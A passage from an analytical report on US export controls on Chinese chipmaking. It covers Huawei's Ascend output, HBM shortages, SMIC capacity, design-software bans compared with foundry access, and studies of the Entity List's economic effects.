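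McGuire, who is more pessimistic about SMIC, notes that the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910C's dies. SemiAnalysis agrees that Huawei depended on TSMC dies through 2025 but expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of that year.

The 2025 count supports the higher estimates. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000, and the US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000. McGuire used 400,000 as the median and described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published its forecast of 805,000. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that appears to be its forecast for 2026.

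McGuire's conclusion holds despite the low count. Even in the high scenario, Huawei produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Each Huawei chip is several times slower than an Nvidia chip, so an error of a factor of two in the number of chips changes the comparison little.

Some forecasts sound more optimistic because they measure market share rather than how much China can produce. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. Chinese firms can reach that share simply because Nvidia sells less. The market share figures for 2025 also conflict. TrendForce gives foreign suppliers 34% of the market, while IDC gives Nvidia alone 55%, though the two firms may be counting different things.

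### Memory as a separate limit

The DRAM dies in an HBM stack are made in different factories from the processor, using different processes, so a move by SMIC from 7nm to 5nm would not by itself increase the supply of HBM.

China used to buy its HBM abroad, mostly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM, with full compliance required by 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Including earlier deliveries and stacks from other suppliers, China accumulated 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share of this stockpile in 2026.

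Chinese factories have been slow to replace this supply. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI's projections use these figures, so the two forecasts are not independent. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

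Part of the reason is that ordinary DRAM is so scarce that it currently earns higher margins than HBM. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Wang and colleagues still expect the company to move wafers to HBM, because they assume the Chinese government will press it to.

CXMT also struggles to make HBM well. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that CXMT planned to start production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix of South Korea. Small failure rates per layer add up in HBM because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If those yields are for finished eight-layer stacks, and each layer fails independently,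 then about 84% of CXMT's layers succeed, against 96% at SK Hynix.

*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing critical equipment. Export controls therefore contribute to the HBM shortage, but through rules on memory and memory equipment rather than the 5nm and 7nm limits.

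Huawei's announcements make its position look stronger than it is. The company said in September 2025 that all its planned Ascends would use HBM of its own design, according to Fortune, but designing memory does not give it the capacity to manufacture it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei therefore aims the chip at "prefill", the stage when a model processes the user's text, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth. It keeps the scarce faster memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

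As of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks too high. Without those chips, Huawei's total falls to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3.3% of Nvidia's output.

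### What limits output now

Whether SMIC could make more logic dies than Huawei can use depends on the two inputs that outsiders know least about. The table shows the share of SMIC's yearly wafers at 7nm and below needed to meet Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, if SMIC makes every die and 80% of the chips survive packaging.

| SMIC's capacity | 20% of dies work | 50% of dies work |
|---|---|---|
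| 20,000 wafers a month | 67% | 27% |
| 60,000 wafers a month | 22% | 9% |

In three of the four cases, SMIC has plenty of wafers left. In the worst case, Ascend chips would take two thirds of its capacity and compete with Huawei's phone processors for wafers. Poor yield could then limit output as much as memory does.

Huawei's choices suggest that memory is scarcer than logic dies. It is putting about 1.5 million dies into 950PRs with slow memory, which would be strange if dies were harder to get. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also fit this. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. The 950's smaller dies show that Huawei worries about yield too, but a better yield would not give it more HBM.

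The number of lithography machines does not currently seem to limit how many chips China can make. McGuire told Congress that Chinese buyers took 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the type used for 7nm, in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. But SMIC depends on ASML to service them, so existing capacity could shrink if the servicing stopped. Whether packaging limits production is harder to judge because the 80% yield is an assumption, but Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths.

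The process node mainly limits each chip's performance. With the same memory and a 5nm process, Huawei could build about as many Ascends as now, and each would be somewhat faster. That limit will matter more as CXMT expands. On Epoch AI's figures, by 2028 Nvidia will have eleven times as much memory as Huawei and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so Huawei will need better chips as well as more HBM to catch up.

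## What happened when Chinese designers lost software or foundries

Forecasts of Huawei's output are based on wafer and memory supply and assume that the company can design the chips. The idea of a 5nm design limit, however, is based on the concern that Chinese firms can't design much beyond 5nm without American software. Since 2020 the United States has at different times cut Chinese designers off from foundries, cut them off from software, and allowed them access to both. Comparing the chips these firms released before and after each change is the best available test of which loss matters more.

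### Huawei's three years without TSMC

Huawei lost its software suppliers before it lost its foundry. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, and Synopsys and Cadence stopped selling it new licences and updates. TSMC, as a Taiwanese company, could keep making Huawei's chips for another year. In May 2020, BIS extended its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, to Huawei's chip designs. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries by 14 September.

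Five weeks later, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, its first 5nm phone processor. Richard Yu, the head of its phone business, had already warned that it would be the last high-end Kirin, because nobody could make a successor. Huawei used up its stock and then bought processors from Qualcomm, under American licences that covered only 4G models. The market researcher Counterpoint estimated that HiSilicon's share of the global phone processor market had fallen to zero by the third quarter of 2022.

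In August 2023, Huawei introduced the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made at 7nm. Huawei took almost three years to replace its 5nm chip, and the replacement used a manufacturing process one generation older.

The order of events helps to separate the effects of the two losses. Huawei still released a 5nm chip, the Kirin 9000, almost a year and a half after American software firms stopped selling to it in May 2019. After TSMC stopped making its chips, its next one was at 7nm. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei could keep running the software it already had, and because a phone processor takes two or three years to design, so much of the work on the Kirin 9000 must have been done before the software sales stopped.

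SMIC's circumstances changed during those years too. It kept buying DUV machines after it was itself put on the Entity List, and it was selling simple 7nm chips about a year before the Kirin 9000S appeared. SMIC probably spent some of that year getting the process to work for a larger and more complicated chip, but Huawei also had to redo its layouts for SMIC's transistors, and outsiders can't tell which took longer.

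### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC halted deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer for which it had made matching dies. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Each Ascend 910C uses two, and industry sources told Allen that about 75% of the finished packages worked. The dies would therefore be enough for roughly 750,000 working chips.

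Epoch AI's count of the accelerators Huawei had already built allows a rough check. It gives 300,000 910Bs with one die each and 610,000 910Cs with two, and assumes that 80% survive packaging:

(300,000 + 2 × 610,000) ÷ 0.8 = 1.9 million dies

Two million TSMC dies would therefore have covered all of Huawei's production of both models. SMIC also made some dies, so Huawei may have had a surplus. But the match between TSMC's supply and Huawei's production supports McGuire's suspicion that TSMC, not SMIC, made most of the 910Cs.

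This was a failure of enforcement, since the rules already forbade it. TSMC needed a licence to supply Huawei with any chip. Half a 910C also has a TPP of about 6,250, well over the 4,800 limit that applied to every Chinese customer. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, argue that American allies mostly have the legal powers they need to control advanced chips, but that their capacity and willingness to enforce also matter. Capacity and willingness matter too for a foundry that has to find out who its customer's customer is. BIS reportedly told TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7nm and below, and the foundry rule followed two months later.

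Huawei had a design ready for production in the millions, and it got the dies from TSMC. The dies were 7nm, so they don't show whether Huawei could design at 5nm, but they do show how much difference a good foundry makes to volume. Making 2 million working dies of this size takes about 49,000 wafers at 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and about 182,000 at 0.3. The higher figure is nine months of SMIC's entire output at 7nm and below, if its capacity was 20,000 wafers a month. Both defect rates are illustrative.

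### Xiaomi's 3nm phone chip

Xiaomi launched the XRING O1 on 22 May 2025. TSMC makes this phone processor on its 3nm process, one generation beyond the supposed 5nm limit for Chinese designers.

The August 2022 software rule covers tools for designing gate-all-around transistors. It did not stop Xiaomi, because TSMC's 3nm process still uses FinFETs, and Xiaomi could license the same kind of software that designers use for 5nm or 7nm. TSMC has since switched to gate-all-around transistors at 2nm, so the rule will affect Xiaomi if it wants to move to 2nm.

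The foundry rules didn't restrict Xiaomi's XRING O1 either. Xiaomi isn't on the Entity List, and the chip has 19 billion transistors, below the 30 billion threshold that TSMC had to check for at the time.

Xiaomi had designed only one phone processor before the XRING O1, the 28nm Surge S1 of 2017. It spent about 13.5 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) over four years on the new chip and built a team of more than 2,500 people. It licensed the processor and graphics cores from Arm, a British company, and bought the modem from MediaTek, so the chip is weaker evidence of Chinese design skill than it looks. But it does show that a firm with money can buy much of the skill it lacks, provided it has a foundry to make its chips.

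Huawei has designed phone processors for much longer than Xiaomi, and it develops its own cores. Yet the fastest core in Huawei's 2026 flagship runs at 3.1 GHz, while Xiaomi's first 3nm chip ran at 3.9 GHz. Clock speed depends on the core's design as well as the manufacturing process, and a fast clock doesn't guarantee a fast chip, but better engineering alone is unlikely to explain Xiaomi's higher clock speed.

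### Six weeks without American software

The day after the XRING launch, the Commerce Department told suppliers of EDA software that they now needed a licence to ship to customers in China. Evertiq's *U.S. imposes new export restrictions on chip design software to China* relays a Reuters report that Cadence and Siemens EDA had received letters. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told analysts that his company had not received one, but it did the next day. The new requirement was broader than the 2022 rule, which covered only tools for one type of transistor.

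A former Commerce official cited by Evertiq said that the first Trump administration had considered such a ban and rejected it as too extreme. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records that the Commerce Department reversed the ban in early July. It did so as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own controls on rare earths, not because of the ban's results.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* named Xiaomi, Lenovo and Bitmain, a maker of mining chips, among the affected customers. They could keep using the software they had, but they lost the updates and technical support they need when preparing a chip for manufacture in Taiwan. TSMC keeps revising the design kits for its newest processes, and older software may not handle the revisions. A firm designing for an older, more settled process can manage without updates for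 longer. The Financial Times also reported that some smaller Chinese companies were using pirated copies, which a halt in sales affects even less.

The stop lasted six weeks, a small part of a design project that takes years, and no Chinese firm is known to have abandoned a chip because of it. It affected the American suppliers sooner. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's in the previous year. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts when the letter arrived. In September it reported disappointing sales of its ready-made circuit designs, which it blamed partly on the restrictions, saying they had disrupted new projects in China, and partly on problems at a large foundry customer.

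Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, and shares in Empyrean and Primarius jumped when the news came out. That doesn't mean designers switched. A company halfway through a 3nm chip would have had to redo work with tools that cover only part of the design process, and by July it could buy the American ones again. The longer-term effect is on trust, because a Chinese firm that has lost its software once without warning has good reason to try a domestic tool on its next project, at least for the steps where one exists.

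Tom's Hardware cites people who say Chinese design software is good enough for 7nm and older nodes. Empyrean has the widest range of tools. Primarius is strongest in modelling how transistors behave, and Semitronix specialises in electrical testing and finding the causes of poor yield. In March 2023 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chair, said that Huawei and its partners had built tools for designing chips at 14nm and above. Huawei's 7nm Kirin 9000S came out five months later, so the company had probably designed it at least partly with older American software.

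Chinese design tools probably reach about the same node as Chinese factories because their developers rely on foundry data. They use measurements from a foundry to correct a tool's predictions of how real transistors and wires will behave. Empyrean can get this data from Chinese foundries, but it has a harder time getting it for TSMC's newest processes, particularly since BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Better Chinese factories would therefore help Chinese software much more than better software would help the factories.

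### The suspensions of November 2026

BIS's new foundry rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the Financial Times reported the same day that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers. The Straits Times reported that TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16nm and below until the customer had an American licence. Chinese designers could still order 28nm and 40nm chips, but TSMC ruled out HBM and advanced packaging for them. Chips already in transit on 19 November have until 21 December to reach their destination, according to *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), an article on the Japanese phone news site すまほん!!.

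A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7nm process up to that day. Reuters could not establish under what arrangements. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that Samsung's affected customers include Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Samsung stopped only some of what it makes for them, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back shipments to some developers from other countries while it checked them.

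*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a 28 November article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, gives the fullest account of which firms lost what. It explains that a mainland company cannot apply to become an approved designer, but can ask BIS in advance to classify a particular chip as uncontrolled or wait for the foundry to get a licence. Firms that had already obtained classifications carried on. ASR, which designs wireless chips, denied that TSMC had stopped its 12nm production, and SigmaStar, which makes chips for security cameras, said that all its advanced products had been cleared.

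Firms that had relied on the transistor count are in trouble, as is any firm with a new product. They include designers of 3nm to 7nm phone processors and of driver-assistance chips, some of whom had adjusted their designs to stay under 30 billion transistors. Makers of signal processors for optical links in data centres are also affected. Their chips have only a few billion transistors but need a 7nm or 5nm process. Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo may face delays, including to the XRING O3, a successor to Xiaomi's 3nm chip.

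An industry source told the Financial Times that BIS will probably grant licences for phone chips, but that the wait could still disrupt production considerably. A product director at a semiconductor company in Shenzhen told 经济观察报 that a delay of a few months could upset plans for new products in the first half of 2027. The rule may therefore mostly delay consumer chips rather than block them, but designers of AI chips have less reason to expect a licence.

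### China's answer so far

The Chinese government responded on 17 November, before the first reports of suspended orders. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but named none and asked to settle the dispute through consultation. A foreign ministry spokesman used similar language in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) notes that a meeting between Xi and Trump was days away, which gave Beijing a reason to threaten without yet acting.

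The AI chip companies responded that they could manufacture at home. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported on 26 November that Biren already used Chinese suppliers for both manufacturing and packaging. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said business was normal and they were working with Chinese partners. A supplier told 经济观察报 that MetaX has more or less completed a domestic supply chain for its C600 chip.

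Biren's shares fell by almost 25% on 25 November, although it was one of the companies that said it no longer needed a foreign foundry. *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (魏, 2026) attributes the sell-off to the new rule and to unconfirmed rumours that Samsung was investigating the owners behind its Chinese customers. Shares in the design-tool makers Primarius and Empyrean fell by 18% and 7% the same day, whereas both had risen when Washington stopped software sales in 2025. The difference might be because designers without a foundry have less use for design tools, but Chinese chip shares as a whole also fell by 7% that day, so of the two, only Primarius did clearly worse than the sector.

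The doubts about domestic capacity were reasonable. SMIC ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and had slowed trial production to fill urgent orders. An analyst told 经济观察报 that Chinese foundries had allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would only start to arrive in the second half. Moving a design from TSMC or Samsung also takes months, because the firm has to redo the layout, wait for a trial batch and have customers test the chips.

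The supplier expected Huawei to account for most of the domestic AI chips delivered in 2027, with Alibaba's T-Head second. The rule may therefore hurt Huawei's Chinese competitors more than Huawei, which lost access to TSMC years ago and already has capacity at SMIC. The foundries lose business too. Concern was also reported about Samsung's foundry and about Korean packaging companies, which had used the old exemption to process orders quickly. TSMC is less exposed, since customers in mainland China provided only 5% of its revenue in the third quarter, down from 8% a year earlier.

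### Design skill or access to a foundry

The phone processors allow the clearest comparison, because the performance limits on AI chips never held them back.

| Designer and year | American design software | Foundry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Older versions, no updates | TSMC | 5nm |
| Huawei, 2023 | Probably older versions, with Chinese tools | SMIC | 7nm |
| Xiaomi, 2025 | Current versions | TSMC | 3nm |

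Each company used roughly the best process its foundry could offer at the time. Huawei's access to American software barely changed between 2020 and 2023, but its foundry changed and its chips went back a generation. Xiaomi had far less experience than Huawei but used TSMC and got two generations ahead. Access to a foundry therefore looks like the constraint on the node, and the supposed 5nm design limit has not held back any company that could use TSMC.

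Design skill affects how good a chip is, and it probably explains much of Apple's lead over Huawei in work done per clock cycle. But a Chinese designer can't make up for a lost foundry with skill alone. After Huawei lost its foundry, it went three years without a new flagship processor.

The loss of TSMC in November 2026 matters for AI chips mainly because it limits how many can be made. The affected designers were using 7nm, which SMIC can also manufacture, but SMIC has few wafers to spare and probably gets fewer working dies from each than TSMC does. A licence to order from TSMC would not fully solve the problem, because Chinese customers would still have to compete for wafers. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand for its advanced processes far exceeded supply.

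Software could become the tighter constraint for a Chinese firm that wants a 2nm chip from TSMC. The firm now needs controlled gate-all-around tools as well as permission to use the foundry, and Chinese suppliers don't yet offer a full replacement for those tools. Until November 2026, Xiaomi was probably the company closest to this position. It now needs a licence or a classification even for its next FinFET chip.

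## What company accounts and trade figures show

The strongest objection to export controls is that they shift business to Chinese firms. For example, when a Chinese designer loses access to TSMC or Samsung, SMIC gains a customer. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that sales in China pay for American research and keep Chinese chipmakers from building scale. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to the newest technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" its push for self-reliance. If the objection is right, company accounts and patents should show weaker American firms and more inventive Chinese ones.

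### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It follows each supplier's accounts from three years before the listing to three years after, and compares them with those of American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a listed customer. Relative to that group, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%.

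In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. These figures don't estimate lost sales.

The suppliers also gave up more business than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that these customers would resell to listed firms or be listed next. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

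The study by Crosignani and colleagues covers suppliers in many industries, and its accounts end in 2022, so it measures the effects of listing individual firms and hardly captures the controls of October 2022. In their main analysis of accounts, they left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because the first listing of their customer was not the one that hurt their share price most. This tilts the sample toward larger losses, although they report similar but less precise results with all the suppliers.

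Chipmakers alone can suffer very large losses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a forecast that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. ITIF has also modelled American losses, but for a full break with the Chinese market, which would go far beyond the controls in force.

Lost revenue supports the objection only if it leads to less research, and there is little sign of that so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared chip companies' research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after the controls of 2019 and 2022. It found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The sample is small, and the AI boom began soon after the 2022 controls, so some of these companies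 had plenty of money for research even without their Chinese customers.

### Research and patents in China

Economists have studied the Chinese side with the same basic method, called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

If listed firms' patents grow by 5% while similar unlisted firms' patents grow by 15%, the estimated effect of the controls is 10 percentage points lower patent growth, even though the listed firms filed more patents than before. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the unlisted firms' growth matches what the listed firms' growth would have been without the controls.

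The best evidence for the objection comes from an older policy. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had planned to restrict 77 categories of products but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

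Three other studies look at the Entity List: *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper; *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025); and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

| Study | Comparison group | Effect on the affected Chinese firms |
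|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products that BIS dropped from the 2007 rule | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Unlisted firms with similar patent histories | Patents down 10%, or 14% when adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Similar unlisted firms | No significant change in research spending; total assets down |
| Albertson and colleagues | Similar unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, employees down 33%, no significant change in solvency |

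The 2007 rule cut the affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States by 90%, and purchases from other countries did not make up for the loss. Chinese suppliers of the same products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies, as the objection predicts.

But BIS chose the 18 dropped products by looking first at their military use, then at how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them too. Importers of the products that stayed on the list may therefore have worked in fields that Beijing already wanted to support. China also reformed its patent system in 2006, just before the rule, so Cao and colleagues exclude earlier patents. The reform applied to both groups of importers, but it may not have affected them equally.

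Patent studies disagree about the effect of the Entity List. The World Bank study by Cao and colleagues found a decline in patenting, while *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that patent applications rose at firms traded on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Cao and colleagues' results suggest how both could be true. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, while firms without such partners filed more patents overall. Being put on the Entity List seems to hurt companies that lose foreign colleagues and may push the others to do more themselves. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared technologies instead of firms and found that American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields than in others.

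Some of the evidence for higher research spending may reflect shrinking firms instead. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised "R&D investment intensity" by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of the firm's size, such as its assets or sales. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million has an intensity of 10%. If its assets shrink to 86 million and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 11.6%. Hayakawa and Yang examined assets and research spending separately, and found that assets fell while spending showed no significant change.

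Huawei's research spending kept growing after BIS listed the company in 2019, but more slowly than before. According to figures in Hayakawa and Yang, it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or 19% a year, and then to 161.5 billion in 2022, or 12% a year.

The MITRE study found a 58% fall in revenue among firms on the Entity List, but this figure is probably a poor guide to the list's effect on SMIC or Huawei. Only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese entities had enough data, and these averaged about 640 employees and yearly revenue of 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before listing. The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years, so it misses those that collapsed quickly. On the other hand, a listed firm can move its business to a new company with another name, and the data would then show a loss of revenue that never happened.

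The evidence on productivity is contradictory too. Hayakawa and Yang found that output per worker gradually rose at listed firms. In the MITRE study, revenue fell faster than employment, so revenue per worker fell.

### Stockpiles and Chinese-made machines

Chinese firms also respond to controls by buying early. Hayakawa and Yang divided listed firms by how BIS treats licence applications from their suppliers. Firms built up their inventories if their suppliers might still get a licence. Those whose suppliers were likely to be refused did not, but they received more government subsidies.

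Chinese buyers have behaved the same way with chipmaking machines, on a larger scale. Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese firms bought more from ASML after American controls blocked similar technology, and that the Dutch government restricted these sales only years later. McGuire's figures fit this account, with Chinese buyers taking far more of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 than in 2021 or 2022. High imports after a new rule are therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, since buyers may be stocking up because they expect the next rule to work. Stockpiled machines also last much longer than stockpiled HBM, because a factory can run a lithography machine for many years if somebody services it.

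Chinese factories are also buying more at home. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese-made machines were about 35% of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. They accounted for only about 23% of the money spent on new machines, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same purchases, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average imported one:

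(23 ÷ 35) ÷ (77 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.55

Chinese companies may charge less for the same kind of machine, and they sell few of the most expensive kinds. Tavenner (2026) finds in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for CSET, that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in machines that deposit thin films, etch and clean wafers, or implant charged atoms in the silicon. Lithography remains one of their weakest areas. They lost some market share in tools for assembly, testing and packaging, where American controls are generally looser.

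This pattern gives the objection some support, because Chinese toolmakers gained in the kinds of machines the controls mainly cover. But the controls are strictest for lithography, where the Chinese industry is still weak. Losing a foreign supplier creates demand for a domestic one, but this helps only if a domestic company can build the machine. Part of the recent shift has also been attributed to a worldwide equipment shortage, which would have sent some buyers to Chinese suppliers even without the controls.

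*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, but mostly without better margins. The two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Orders now extend into 2027, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026), though late deliveries of components may slow production.

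Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the leading Chinese lithography company. In November 2026 it showed a model of its next "dry" machine at a trade fair. The company says several units have worked on Chinese production lines and helped to make more than 10 million wafers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

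A dry machine has air between the lens and the wafer, while an immersion machine has water there. The difference determines how fine a pattern it can print:

smallest line spacing = 2 × k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, k₁ describes how well the factory controls the process, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Water raises NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. An immersion machine prints lines about 76nm apart in one exposure, so a dry machine using the same light and an equally good process would manage:

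76nm × 1.35 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 110nm

TSMC's 16nm process already has wires 64nm apart. SMEE's dry lithography machine could still help a factory that makes 7nm chips, because the upper layers of wiring are much coarser. A factory can print those layers on Chinese machines and reserve its imported immersion machines for the fine ones. But dry lithography is two steps behind EUV, with immersion in between, and does not replace the machines SMIC needs for its finest layers.

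### SMIC's third quarter of 2026

SMIC's latest results look like a success for Chinese self-reliance. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 reached a record $3.19 billion, and net profit was 123.4% higher than a year earlier. Customers in China provided 90.8% of sales. Industry observers quoted by Ma see the results as a sign that China's shift to domestic chips is now irreversible.

SMIC does not publish its revenue by node, but its average price per wafer suggests most of its output is older chips. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer. A 12-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area, so the equivalent price is about $2,270. In CSET's cost model, TSMC's 2020 price for a 12-inch wafer was $3,984 at 16/12nm and $9,346 at 7nm.

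The same numbers provide a rough check on the two estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below. The table assumes that SMIC sells all the wafers in each estimate at CSET's 7nm price.

| | 20,000 advanced wafers a month | 60,000 advanced wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of SMIC's total capacity | 4% | 12% |
| Share of its revenue | 18% | 53% |
| Average price left for its other wafers (12-inch equivalent) | $1,940 | $1,180 |

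Advanced chips are a small share of SMIC's output by volume on either estimate, but they could account for more than half of its revenue. The larger estimate implies that SMIC charges very little for everything else it makes, which seems unlikely when its factories are nearly full. The accounts therefore fit the smaller estimate better, unless Huawei pays SMIC much less for 7nm wafers than CSET assumes in its model. If the smaller estimate is right, SMIC has few wafers to spare for AI chips.

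SMIC's own explanation for the quarter also points to older processes. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that AI-related demand for BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers had grown faster than expected. BCD chips combine low-voltage logic with higher-voltage transistors and have many uses, including power management in electronic equipment. Chipmakers normally produce them on nodes far older than 7nm. An AI data centre needs many such chips whoever makes its accelerators, so SMIC can profit from the AI boom even if it makes no Ascend chips.

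Phone chips, SMIC's best-documented 7nm product, did not drive the growth. The smartphone share of its wafer revenue fell from 21.5% to 14.3% within a year. In dollars, smartphone revenue fell by roughly a tenth, while total revenue rose by a third. The category includes many simple chips as well as Huawei's Kirin processors, so the drop doesn't show that SMIC made fewer Kirins.

The jump in profit is even weaker evidence about nodes. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, and those costs stay much the same whether a factory is full or half empty, so filling the factories with 28nm or 55nm orders raises profit quickly. Profit also depends on SMIC's stakes in investment funds. Profit from operations rose by a third from the second quarter to the third, but net profit fell by 10.6%, mainly because those stakes went from a gain to a loss.

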